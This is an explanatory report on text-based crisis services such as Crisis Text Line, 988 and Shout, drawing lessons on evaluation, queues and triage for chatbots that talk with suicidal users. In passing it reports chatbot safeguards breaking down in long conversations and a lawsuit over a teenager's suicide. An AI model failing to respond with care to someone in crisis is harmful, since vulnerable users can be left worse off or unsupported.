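# Lessons from text-based crisis services for deploying AI in emergencies

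## What text crisis services are, and why people now take crises to AI

A text crisis service connects people in crisis with a trained counselor, called a responder, by text message or web chat. Responders may be paid or volunteer. The crisis may involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it may also be panic, a breakup, or a night that someone cannot face alone. These services have existed for more than a decade. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have also taken the same troubles to general-purpose chatbots, which are AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that companies build for everyday use rather than crisis care. Their developers have run into problems that crisis services met years earlier, such as how to tell a bad night from an emergency using only typed words, and when to send help to someone who has not asked for it. The services' record is probably the closest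 thing developers have to a guide, but it is less clear how much of it applies to chatbots, because they differ from responders in important ways.

A text crisis service helps people through the conversation itself, whereas texting an emergency number such as 911 reaches a dispatcher who sends police or an ambulance.

### The main services

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers reply to people at any hour. It counted more than 1.5 million contacts in 2025, its highest annual total, and over 700,000 hours of volunteer time (Crisis Text Line, 2026). Starting in 2018, organizations in Canada, Ireland and the UK adapted its model on a shared technology platform. According to *Interconnected Issue #1*, the four services together have trained more than 120,000 volunteers and held nearly 17 million conversations.

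The 988 Lifeline is the US national suicide and crisis line, which people reach by call, text or chat. It adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. A federal health agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, oversees it and a nonprofit administers the network, but the counselors who reply work at more than 200 independent centers. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that monthly texts rose from 33,279 in July 2022 to 119,747 in September 2025, while chats rose from 75,441 to 92,936. Most contacts are still calls, with about 460,000 in September 2025, but texts have grown much faster.

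The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line, which takes calls, texts and chats from veterans and their families and friends. Callers to 988 can choose a menu option that transfers them to it. GAO did not list it among the services in the 988 totals, so its contacts are presumably additional to those totals.

In the UK the main text crisis service is Shout, which the charity Mental Health Innovations launched in May 2018. The charity reported that Shout held 585,988 conversations with 239,256 people in 2024/25, or about two and a half per texter. Imperial College London's *Part 6* explains that Shout counts texters by mobile number, so someone who changes number counts twice. Nearly 4,000 volunteers wrote most of the replies. Clinicians in the UK and New Zealand supervise them, which gives Shout expert cover around the clock. Paid practitioners take some of the night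 conversations. In ten areas of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, mental health professionals reply instead of volunteers.

### One conversation, from first text to survey

When someone texts Shout, the first reply is automatic. On services like this, that reply typically confirms that the message has arrived and links to the terms of service, so a person in distress is sent conditions about privacy and records before anyone has read their message. While the texter waits, Shout also sends a link to a page of tips, videos and coping strategies.

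The 988 Lifeline does some sorting before a counselor responds. Texters and chatters choose a service from a menu, and chatters also fill in a short survey that asks for their zip code. The network routes texts by the phone's area code, which may be for a state where the person no longer lives. If no local counselor responds within about five minutes, the network sends the text or chat to a national backup center.

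Texters then join a queue. Shout's software looks for signs of high risk in the wording of the first message and moves those texters forward. This is triage, which orders people by urgency instead of time of arrival. Waiting seems to affect people in opposite ways. On the panel of past users who advised on Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away*, one member found that just having texted let her put her worries aside until someone could help. Another called the automated messages "heartbreaking" because each one looks for a second as if a person has arrived.

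When a responder is free, they greet the texter, ask what has happened, and listen before offering anything. At some point they ask directly about suicide. Suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan or intent to act) is common on these lines, and one in three people who text Shout have such thoughts. The responder then carries out a risk assessment, asking about thoughts, plan, intent, access to means and past attempts to judge how immediate the danger is.

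The next step depends on the texter's answers. A texter at high risk who can stay safe for now works with the responder to write a short safety plan, which covers warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and how to put the means of suicide out of reach. If the responder and supervisor judge the danger imminent, they may turn to active rescue, which is sending emergency services to the person, without consent if necessary. Most conversations end with neither, even among people with suicidal thoughts. By April 2024 Shout had held nearly 2.5 million conversations, and Imperial College London reported more than 38,000 safety plans and nearly 33,000 emergency interventions, or roughly 1.5% and 1.3% of conversations.

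More often the responder closes with a referral, such as the name of a talking therapy service or a local helpline. In a warm handoff, the responder connects the person directly to the next helper instead of only giving a number. After the conversation ends, Shout invites the texter to fill in a feedback survey, and the volunteer records what the conversation was about. Much of what Shout has published about its texters comes from those two forms, and people who leave upset or halfway through are probably less likely to fill in the survey.

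In the first six months of a Shout service for Birmingham and Solihull, Mental Health Innovations counted 807 texters. Of these, 99 returned, more than half of them within 48 hours.

### Who texts, and who holds back

Most texters are young. About 60% of Shout's texters are under 25, and under-18s who contact Crisis Text Line raise suicide more often than any other subject. In 2023/24, 41% of Shout's texters identified as LGBTQ+ and 19% as autistic, both many times the national rate.

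Privacy explains much of texting's appeal. A person can text in a full house, or in the same room as an abuser, without being overheard, and Shout's messages do not appear on the phone bill. Several members of the users' panel valued the time texting gives them to work out what they feel, and a deaf member said she struggles with phone calls, especially when distressed. Volunteers reported that more than half of the texters they spoke with wanted someone who did not know them, found texting easier than speaking, or both.

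The other large reason is having no one else to talk to. Around a third of Shout's texters told volunteers they had no friend, relative or trusted adult they could talk to. Nearly two-thirds of Crisis Text Line's texters in rural America gave this reason. In Ireland, spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) reports that 60% of the sister service's texters said they had never told anyone before. When Shout asked its national texters what they would have done without the service, over half said they would not have sought help at all. That last figure is best taken as a rough indication, because people who answer a service's own survey are likely to think well of it.

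*Young Adults With Suicidal Ideation*, from MDedge, summarizes a small Oregon survey in which Kate LaForge and colleagues questioned 118 people aged 18 to 24 who had suicidal ideation and money troubles. Of the 55 who had texted a crisis line, 78% said they had no one else to talk to, 71% felt like a burden to others and 65% preferred anonymity. Of the 63 who had never texted one, 84% had heard of such services. They held back for reasons that more advertising would do little to change: they thought texting would not help (46%), were embarrassed (41%) or wanted to solve the problem themselves (35%).

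The Oregon texters were more likely than the others to have a mental health provider and to have been hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or an attempt. This is evidence against the idea that text lines mainly reach people whom the health system has missed. But in the UK, 43% of Shout's texters said they did not use public mental health services, so perhaps both groups are large. Relying on the exact percentages would be rash, because the Oregon researchers recruited partly through social media and three-quarters of their sample had a minority gender or sexual orientation.

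### The same crises in a chatbot

Nearly every reason for texting a crisis line is also a reason for typing into a chatbot. Typing is silent, the chatbot has no connection to the family, and users need not worry about being a burden. A chatbot may also spare people the embarrassment that kept some of the Oregon group away. People do seem to use AI this way. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

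Some people in crisis tell a chatbot what they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her parents had thought her anxiety was due to a job search.

The most-quoted estimate of how often people take crises to AI comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society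 calculated that the first figure amounts to 1.2 million people. That is about five times as many people in one week as texted Shout in a year. The comparison gives only the order of magnitude, because ChatGPT has users worldwide and Shout serves one country.

The 0.15% is an estimate of the share of users who typed certain things. It leaves out users who only hint, and probably many who have suicidal ideation without a plan, so it likely understates how many users are suicidal. But false alarms could also inflate the figure. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate them to catch a useful share of rare conversations, and a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would by itself produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI gave no error rates for its detector alongside the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

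The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal or that its users are unusually troubled, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal ones. GAO cited an estimate that 14.3 million US adults, roughly one in twenty, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate comes from a yearly survey, so it is not comparable to a weekly count of messages. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 would overstate the number of people in a year, because some of the same people will turn up week after week.

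OpenAI gave no newer rate in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) or *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The number of weekly users, however, had passed one billion by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the old rate, that would mean more than 1.5 million people a week. It is hard to say whether that rate still holds. OpenAI warned in 2025 that the estimate might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with it.

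### Where a chatbot differs from a responder

OpenAI did not set out to run anything like a crisis line. Khaleej Times reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI says it has since trained its models to recognize distress and refer people to 988 in the United States, the helpline charity Samaritans in the UK, and a directory of helplines in other countries. Some of the people referred to these services will have to wait in a queue.

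ChatGPT has no queue and answers at once at any hour, while the average wait for a reply to a text on the 988 Lifeline has ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, depending on the month. But a chat with an AI can also run on for hours, whereas a human responder works toward ending the conversation because the shift ends and others are waiting. OpenAI's safeguards have broken down in long conversations, and the company has said it is working to keep them reliable.

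Text crisis services and ChatGPT also differ in memory. A returning texter will probably get a different volunteer, and Shout knows nothing about a person's background until they share it. ChatGPT may carry a great deal over from one conversation to the next. Since May 2026 this has included short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. Such a note could help the model detect danger in a question that looks harmless, but the person may not know that this record of their worst moments exists.

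Crisis services and chatbot developers also differ in their responsibility for the people who message them. Shout's volunteers are not clinicians, but clinicians supervise them, and in the NHS areas the professionals who reply follow set procedures for assessing and acting on risk. A chatbot's developer takes on no clinical duty of care, which is a professional's obligation to look after a particular patient. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility. PolitiFact reported that the company argued he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for "suicide" or "self-harm". A ChatGPT user can therefore breach the contract by sending the kind of message that crisis lines exist to answer. It is for the courts to decide whether developers owe such users some ordinary legal duty, short of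 a clinical one, and a California court has gathered a number of the cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding.

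## Judging whether a text crisis service helps

A company whose chatbot talks with suicidal people needs a way to tell whether those conversations help, whatever the courts decide about a developer's legal duty. Crisis services have been asking this about their own work for years. Most people who answer their surveys say the conversation helped, and close to half of suicidal texters and chatters report feeling less suicidal by the end. The evidence that these services prevent suicide attempts or deaths is much weaker, mostly for reasons that also apply to chatbots.

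### What people say when the conversation ends

Much of the evidence on text and chat comes from a group led by Madelyn Gould at Columbia University. Their 2021 study of the Lifeline's web chat used the survey that people fill in before a chat and an optional one afterward. The group had 39,911 pre-chat surveys and could link 13,130 of them to a post-chat survey, so they could compare the same person's distress before and after. It fell significantly. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, later set these results beside new ones from Crisis Text Line. In the chat study, 66.8% found the chat helpful, and 45% of suicidal chatters felt less suicidal. (The 2022 paper gives the first figure in one place for all chatters and in another for suicidal ones. Since 84% of chatters were suicidal, the difference is probably small.)

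The Crisis Text Line study covers a year from October 2017. After each conversation the service automatically sent the texter an optional survey, which first asked whether the conversation was helpful. Of 380,850 people who had texted about themselves, 85,877 answered at least that question, and 86.5% of those said yes. The researchers looked at suicidal feelings only among texters whose counselors had recorded suicidal thoughts. In that group 46.1% felt less suicidal afterward, 25.3% felt the same, 5.1% felt more suicidal and 23.5% skipped the question.

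The 46.1% is a share of the whole group, including those who skipped the question. Among people who answered, 60% felt less suicidal and nearly 7% felt more suicidal. According to the abstract, nearly 90% of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, but the 86.5% in the results is for all texters, and suicidal texters were somewhat less likely than others to say it was helpful.

The difference between 86.5% and 66.8% also doesn't show that texting works better than chat. Only 23% of the texters were suicidal, compared with 84% of the chatters, and the two services had nearly the same results on the question about suicidal feelings.

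Some groups did much worse than the average. Among suicidal texters who had more than ten conversations in the year, 10.3% felt more suicidal at the end, compared with 3.9% of those who had only one. People who are getting worse probably text more, so this doesn't show that repeated texting does harm. Asking texters only whether the conversation helped would have missed a problem among children under 14. They were more likely than texters aged 14 to 24 to call it helpful, but the suicidal ones among them had about one and a half times the odds of ending it more suicidal.

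The answer most closely linked to a good result was whether texters felt their counselor was genuinely concerned about them. Of those who strongly agreed, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. But each texter answered both questions within about a minute, so their overall impression could explain much of the link.

### What people say later

A survey at the end of a conversation can't show whether the relief lasts. The best evidence on that comes from telephone calls, not texts. Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they had called one of 12 Lifeline centers in 2020 or 2021 (*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, 2025). Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped at least a little, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Yet 40.8%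 had thought about killing themselves again since the call. In a 2007 study by the same group, the figure was 43.2%.

The 88.1% is not a count of lives saved. When asked how likely they had been to act on their thoughts, 111 callers said "not at all likely". Yet only 44 callers said the question about being stopped did not apply to them, 7 said the call had not stopped them at all, and 3 gave no answer. At least 57 people must therefore have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call stopped them. Answers to the question seem to reflect gratitude as well as prevention.

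About half of the callers had been referred to mental health services, but referral was not significantly associated with any of the three outcomes. Callers who gave the counselor higher ratings for connecting with them, working on the problem and dealing with safety tended to have better outcomes, including less recurrence of suicidal thoughts. Referrals may still help, since counselors may refer the callers who are worst off. But these results suggest that a chatbot developer should not count giving out a hotline number as a success in itself.

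Longer interviews reveal complaints that a yes-or-no question misses. LaForge, Teo and colleagues, who also conducted the Oregon survey, interviewed 39 young adults with a history of suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a text service. They reported in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) that many disliked how generic the replies were. One participant asked to skip breathing exercises, which did little for him, but the counselor sent them anyway. Another compared the service to an automated customer service chatbot. Overall, participants described texting as "hit or miss".

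LaForge and colleagues write that no participant reported worse distress from texting, but they quote one person who recalled that it had made them feel "slightly worse" as a teenager. Another participant kept going back without finding the service very helpful, because in a bad moment she took whatever help came to mind first. People in distress who return to a chatbot may be doing the same, so return visits are poor evidence of benefit. The sample is small and from one state, and 85% of participants had a minority sexual orientation, so the study is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

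Ratings were much lower in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a study of software meant to encourage people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. At the start of the study, 16 of its 74 participants had texted a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.19 out of 5 on average. The 25 who had called one gave it an average of 1.12. These groups are tiny, but their ratings are so far below the 86.5% figure that who asks, and when, probably matters a good deal.

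### What the missing answers could hide

In the chat study, 33% of those who filled in the first survey also answered the second, and about two-thirds of them said the chat had helped. That is 22% of the first group (0.33 × 0.668). Whether the chat helped the other 67% is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 22%, if it helped none of them, to 89%, if it helped them all. The width of this range always equals the share who did not answer, so collecting more surveys at the same response rate would not narrow it.

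Crisis Text Line's later figures show this. *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) found that 87% of texters considered the conversation helpful, based on more than 450,000 people over seven years, about five times as many as in the 2022 paper. But slides from the same year (Crisis Text Line, 2023) put the share of texters who complete the survey at about 20%, which makes the possible range slightly wider than before.

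The Lifeline interviewers achieved a much higher response rate by putting more effort into getting each response. Counselors asked 1,169 suicidal callers for permission to contact them, and 77% agreed. The researchers then randomly selected some of those who agreed and interviewed 437 of the 620 who were eligible, or 70.5% (the paper prints 71.3%). Multiplying the two rates gives an effective response rate of about 54%.

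| Service | Answered | Said it helped | Possible share among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline chat | 33% of 39,911 | 66.8% | 22% to 89% |
| Crisis Text Line, 2017–18 | 22.5% of 380,850 | 86.5% | 20% to 97% |
| Crisis Text Line, 2016–23 | about 20% | 87% | 17% to 97% |
| Lifeline calls | about 54% of 1,169 | 97.7% | 53% to 99% |

The ends of these ranges are unrealistic, because nobody expects every texter who did not answer to have had a useless conversation. A more plausible pessimistic guess is that they were half as likely to have been helped as those who did. At Crisis Text Line, that would put the true share at about 53%, well below the 86.5% among those who answered.

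The same arithmetic is more troubling when applied to harm. If suicidal texters answered the survey as often as everyone else, the share of them who finished the conversation more suicidal could in principle be anything from 1% to 84%. The true figure is surely near the low end, but the survey data alone can't confirm this.

Gould and colleagues tried to correct for the missing answers by giving more weight to respondents who resembled the people who didn't answer. They used 237 variables, including the time of day, the length of the conversation and the words in it. The weighting hardly changed the make-up of the sample, which is mildly reassuring. But it can't correct for the most obvious problem, that people may skip the survey because the conversation went badly.

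These figures leave out the people in the most immediate danger and those who gave up early. Crisis Text Line does not send the survey after an active rescue, and the researchers received no surveys from conversations of fewer than ten messages. Lifeline counselors likewise did not approach callers who needed emergency services.

One partial remedy is to ask the responders, who nearly always reply. Crisis Text Line's volunteers file a report after about 95% of conversations. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that counselors at Quebec's online service thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 interventions, thought the user did not after 10%, and were unsure after 34%. Of the 259 suicidal users who answered the service's survey, 82.6% said they felt better. The gap is probably partly because counselors are too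 cautious and partly because satisfied users are more likely to answer the survey. Responders are also judging their own work from typed words alone. An AI system that rated its own crisis conversations would have the same weakness.

### Why good comparisons are rare

Even if everyone answered, the survey wouldn't show how people would have felt without the conversation. People tend to contact a crisis line at their worst moment, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later anyway. In a before-and-after survey, all of that improvement looks like an effect of the service.

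Randomized trials, the usual way to test whether a service helps, are hard to run here because no service can ethically turn away half of the suicidal people who text it. Many texters are also anonymous, and someone in acute distress may struggle to give proper consent to research. Most studies therefore have no comparison group. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, rated two studies of the Veterans Crisis Line as having a high risk of bias. In one of them, 84% of calls ended favorably, but a call counted as favorable if it resolved the problem or the responder made a referral, so the figure reflects what the responder did more than how the caller fared. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, found that all nine studies of telephone lines showed a fall in suicidal distress, though they measured it in different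 ways. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, a study of a German-language chat service, reports high satisfaction among suicidal users but had no standard measure of distress and no follow-up.

Services can ethically compare one kind of help with another. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes a nonrandomized trial in which some counselors used motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change, while others worked as usual. Visitors in both groups had fewer suicidal thoughts and less psychological pain afterward, and no outcome differed significantly between the groups. The two groups may have received much the same help, because the training was short and visitors talked about change far less than the technique aims for (48% of the relevant remarks, against a benchmark of 78%). We can't tell from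 this trial whether the chats caused the improvement, because everyone in it had one.

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are very hard to use as a measure. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 texters die by suicide within a year, about seven times the overall US rate, and a better service would cut this by a fifth. A trial would need roughly 350,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be nearly twice the size of the whole Crisis Text Line study. The researchers would also have to match those people to death records, which is difficult when the service has little more than a phone number.

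### Whether 988 has reduced suicide deaths

With trials out of reach, researchers have looked at suicide deaths across the whole population. In April 2026 Vishal Patel and two colleagues published a research letter in JAMA on suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 after the Lifeline became 988. They fitted a statistical model to deaths from 1999 until the launch in July 2022, then used it to project deaths through the end of 2024. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths after the launch, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 expected. Deaths were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls grew most and 10.6% below where they grew least.

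Fortune (2026) quoted Patel as saying the findings suggest that the federal investment "has translated into measurable reductions in young adult suicide deaths". PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) went further, saying that "the question now is not whether 988 works", even though it acknowledged that the data do not show causality.

The estimate of expected deaths is based on what Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) calls a long upward trend before 2022. If that trend was about to level off for a reason unrelated to 988, the estimate would be too high and the difference would be wrongly attributed to 988. The researchers ran sensible checks for this. Deaths from cancer did not change, and England, which launched no comparable line, saw no similar fall in suicides among young people. Leaving the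 pandemic years out of the model made little difference. But suicides among Americans over 65, who use 988 less, were also 4.5% below projection, so probably either something else was reducing suicides or the model's projections were too high.

The comparison between states is weaker than it looks. Calls grew by 146% in the high-growth states and by 24% in the low-growth ones. A straight line through the two groups' results implies that a state with no growth in calls would still have had about 9% fewer deaths than projected. Most of the national 11% reduction would then be unrelated to how many more calls a state answered. The national reduction is also barely larger than the one in the low-growth states. Unless the ten high-growth states account for less than about 5% of expected deaths, the states in the middle must have had smaller reductions than the low-growth states, so deaths would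 not fall steadily as use increased. Separate models need not add up exactly, so this is a reason for doubt and not a refutation.

Timing alone also can't show whether 988 caused the fall in deaths. ChatGPT came out about four months after 988 launched, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the chatbot had caused much the same fall.

The economists Hansen, Kannan and Zhang took a different approach in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, comparing states by the number of calls they had failed to answer locally before 988. States with large gaps had the most room to improve, and they did answer more of their calls in-state after the launch. If better-staffed lines prevent deaths, suicides should have fallen more in those states than in states with small gaps. The economists found no detectable reduction, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out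 even modest short-run ones.

That is probably the stronger design for judging local capacity, because anything that affected all states alike cancels out. But it can't detect a benefit that all states shared, such as an easier number to remember. It may also understate the benefit of answering a call, since many of the calls a state missed would have gone to a backup center elsewhere. So 988 may have saved some lives everywhere while extra local staff saved few that can be detected.

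Data on later deaths do not settle whether 988 prevents suicides. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) shows that US suicide deaths at all ages peaked in 2022, fell through 2024, and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing. A rise that small, roughly half a percent, could have many causes, and firearm suicides reached a record while suicides by other means continued to fall. Overall, 988 may well have prevented some deaths among young people, but 4,372 is not an estimate of how many. Because the JAMA comparison between states is based on calls, it also provides little evidence about texting.

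### Whether AI helps people in crisis

The evidence for AI is thinner, and much of it concerns people who were not in crisis. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The trial assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group. But the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored the conversations. These precautions were reasonable, but they mean the result can't be assumed to apply to a suicidal person alone with a general-purpose chatbot.

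Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Like the 88.1% figure for Lifeline callers, this relies on people judging what would otherwise have happened. The survey also included only current users, so it missed anyone who had a bad experience and left. The two percentages can't be compared, because most of the students were not in a suicidal crisis when they answered.

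Benchmarks do not fill this gap, because they score the wording of a chatbot's replies and do not measure what happens to the person afterwards. AI could plausibly do better than some responders on the most common complaint from LaForge's participants, since a model can refer to the details of what someone has just written and does not get tired. This might not help users, though. The texters who did best believed that a person was genuinely concerned about them, and it is unclear whether users believe that software is concerned about them, or whether that belief would help them as much.

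### What an AI provider would have to measure

An AI provider could produce a figure like 86.5% within a week by adding a thumbs-up button. For a more useful figure, it would first need a denominator that includes everyone whose conversation showed signs of crisis, even people who left after one message and people for whom someone called emergency services. Its detector will miss some people, so the provider should also check a random sample of conversations that the detector did not flag.

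Measuring a change in distress requires asking the same short question before and after the conversation. The Lifeline's chat can ask it before the conversation starts, but people usually bring up suicide with a chatbot partway through a conversation about something else, and that conversation may have no clear end. A chatbot provider might ask the question once suicide has come up and again a fixed time after the last message. The wording should let people say that they feel worse.

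The provider would then need to ask about suicidal thoughts and attempts some weeks later, as the Lifeline researchers did. They paid callers $50 for an interview, used interviewers with crisis experience who did not work for the centers, and reconnected anyone in serious danger with the center they had first called. This is expensive, but the provider wouldn't have to interview everyone. If it picked 2,000 people at random and got answers from 70% of them, the missing answers would leave a range of possible results 30 percentage points wide, compared with 95 points for a pop-up survey that a million people saw and 5% answered.

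In the same interview, the provider should ask about contact with human help. It already knows whether a user clicked on a hotline link, but not whether the person reached someone, whether that helped, or whether they have since told a friend, a parent or a doctor. It should also ask whether the chatbot made any of this less likely, because a conversation can leave someone feeling better while helping them hide the problem from everyone else.

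Evaluations should count harms separately and report separate results for children and the heaviest users, the groups that gave the most worrying answers at Crisis Text Line. Even if only 5% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week ended a conversation more suicidal, that would be 60,000 people. Some of them would have got worse anyway, so this count would not measure the harm the chatbot caused.

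AI providers could evaluate their services better than crisis services have, because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a careful reply without refusing anyone help. For example, one version could offer a human counselor at once, and another could first spend a few messages on what has happened. Detecting a fall in returning suicidal thoughts from 41% to 36% would take about 1,500 answers in each group, whereas a trial of deaths might need 350,000 people per group. But suicidal users have not agreed to take part in an experiment, so such a trial would need outside ethical review and a rule for stopping early if one version did worse. It would also be better for outsiders to analyze the results. Crisis Text Line helped fund the study of its own service and employed one of the study's authors, both of which the paper disclosed.

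## Answering in time: queues, capacity and triage

Surveys taken after a conversation leave out everyone who gave up before a responder replied. GAO reviewed the 988 Lifeline's monthly answer rates, the share of contacts routed to a center that a responder answers. From July 2022 to September 2025, these ranged from 82% to 100% for texts and from 70% to 99% for chats, so in the worst months 18% of texts and 30% of chats went unanswered. Some of these people had changed their minds or lost their connection, and the data don't distinguish them from those who got tired of waiting.

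Average waits varied even more. The longest monthly average for texts was more than 12 minutes. For chats, the monthly average ranged from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes, while for calls it stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. These averages probably understate how long people wait, because they cover only answered contacts.

An answer rate can also fall because a service has improved. When the network shortened its pre-chat survey, more people finished it and joined the queue. People who abandoned the longer survey had never been counted as unanswered. Officials gave the shorter survey as the main reason for some of the drops in text and chat answer rates at the Lifeline's service for LGBTQ+ youth.

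### Local centers and the national backup

The 988 Lifeline tries to give each person a counselor in their own state, who is more likely to know the local clinics and mobile crisis teams. It has routed calls by the caller's approximate location since September 2024, but it routes texts by area code, which can connect someone to a counselor in another state. Nationwide phone carriers must supply approximate locations for texts by April 2027, and smaller carriers by October 2028.

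The five-minute limit before a text moves to a national backup center is a compromise. A longer limit would give local counselors more chances to answer but would make people wait longer when none is free. For calls the limit is two minutes. In September 2025, 44 states (GAO counts Washington, DC and the territories as states) had local counselors for texts. In the median state among these, local counselors answered only about 60% of texts, and the share ranged from 6% to 95%. Most of the texters they didn't answer presumably waited five minutes and then joined a second queue. Over the whole period, backup centers answered 58% of all texts and local centers 28%, though the local share had reached 43% by the end.

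Sharing backup centers works well when one state is busy and others are quiet, but much less well when every state is busy at once, as in June and July 2024. Text and chat volumes jumped in those months, mainly because of outside advertising campaigns and improvements to the systems. Answer rates fell and waits grew, including at the backup centers. The average wait for a text at the backup centers in their worst month was 21 minutes 24 seconds, including the time before rerouting.

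A service can also lose responders suddenly. The LGBTQ+ youth service took 69,571 contacts in June 2025, 26,594 of them texts and chats, and closed on July 17. The federal agency that oversees 988 said the money had run out. NHPR's *Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people* (2025) reports that one contractor, The Trevor Project, handled about half of the service's contacts. Young people could still text 988, but they could no longer choose a counselor trained for that service. The closure came during a difficult period for all 988 texts and chats, from June to September 2025, which officials attributed to more texts and longer conversations. Monthly totals can't show how much the closure added to the difficulty.

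On the same day, the center with the most staff for Spanish texts and chats also left the network. The backup centers work only in English, so they could not take the overflow. The answer rate for Spanish chats fell from 99% in July 2023 to 76% by September 2025.

The LGBTQ+ service returned at the end of September 2026, after Congress provided $33.1 million, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that use recovered quickly, so demand had evidently persisted.

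### Why a small shortage makes a long wait

The average number of busy responders equals the number of people who text in per hour multiplied by the average length of a conversation in hours. If 100 people text in each hour and conversations average 45 minutes, 75 responders are busy (100 × 0.75). If conversations run 10% longer, handling the same number of people takes 82.5 responders. With 80 on duty, the team finishes about 97 conversations an hour and the queue grows by about three people an hour. After eight hours, about 24 people are waiting, and a new texter can expect to wait about 15 minutes.

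In practice, the queue stops growing once people give up waiting as fast as it would otherwise grow. The service then looks stable, but it answers at most 97% of texters.

Staffing slightly above average demand is not enough either, because texts arrive in bunches. The table gives long-run average waits from Erlang C, the standard formula for queues of this kind, assuming that texts arrive at random and nobody gives up waiting.

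| Responders on duty | Wait if conversations take 45 minutes | Wait if they take 49.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 4 minutes | keeps growing |
| 85 | under 1 minute | about 14 minutes |
| 90 | about 10 seconds | about 2 minutes |

With 85 responders, a change that few of them would notice in a single conversation lengthens the wait from under a minute to 14 minutes. This probably explains much of why waits for texts on 988 vary so much while waits for calls barely change. Text services have fewer local staff, some states do not run them around the clock, and the conversations are long. In September 2025, the average text conversation on 988 lasted 53 minutes, compared with 30 for a chat and 14 for a call. Multiplying these averages by the month's volumes shows that text conversations took about as much total time as calls, although there were nearly four times as many calls.

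Responders spend much of that time waiting for the other person to type, so one responder can handle two or more conversations at once (called concurrency). GAO notes that some 988 counselors do this and that it can shorten waits. Suppose every responder took two texters at a time and this lengthened each conversation from 45 minutes to an hour. The 100 texts an hour would then keep 50 responders busy instead of 75. Texters would get a first answer sooner but slower replies afterwards, and the average wait for an answer would not include those later delays.

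### Putting the most urgent first

A service with too few responders can at least choose who waits. Crisis Text Line's counselors originally read all the waiting messages and made what The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* calls a gut-level decision about whom to take first. The service also drew up a list of 50 words, largely by instinct, and moved anyone who used one of them to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from about July 2017, reports that the list flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal and missed people who described what they were about to do without using a listed word.

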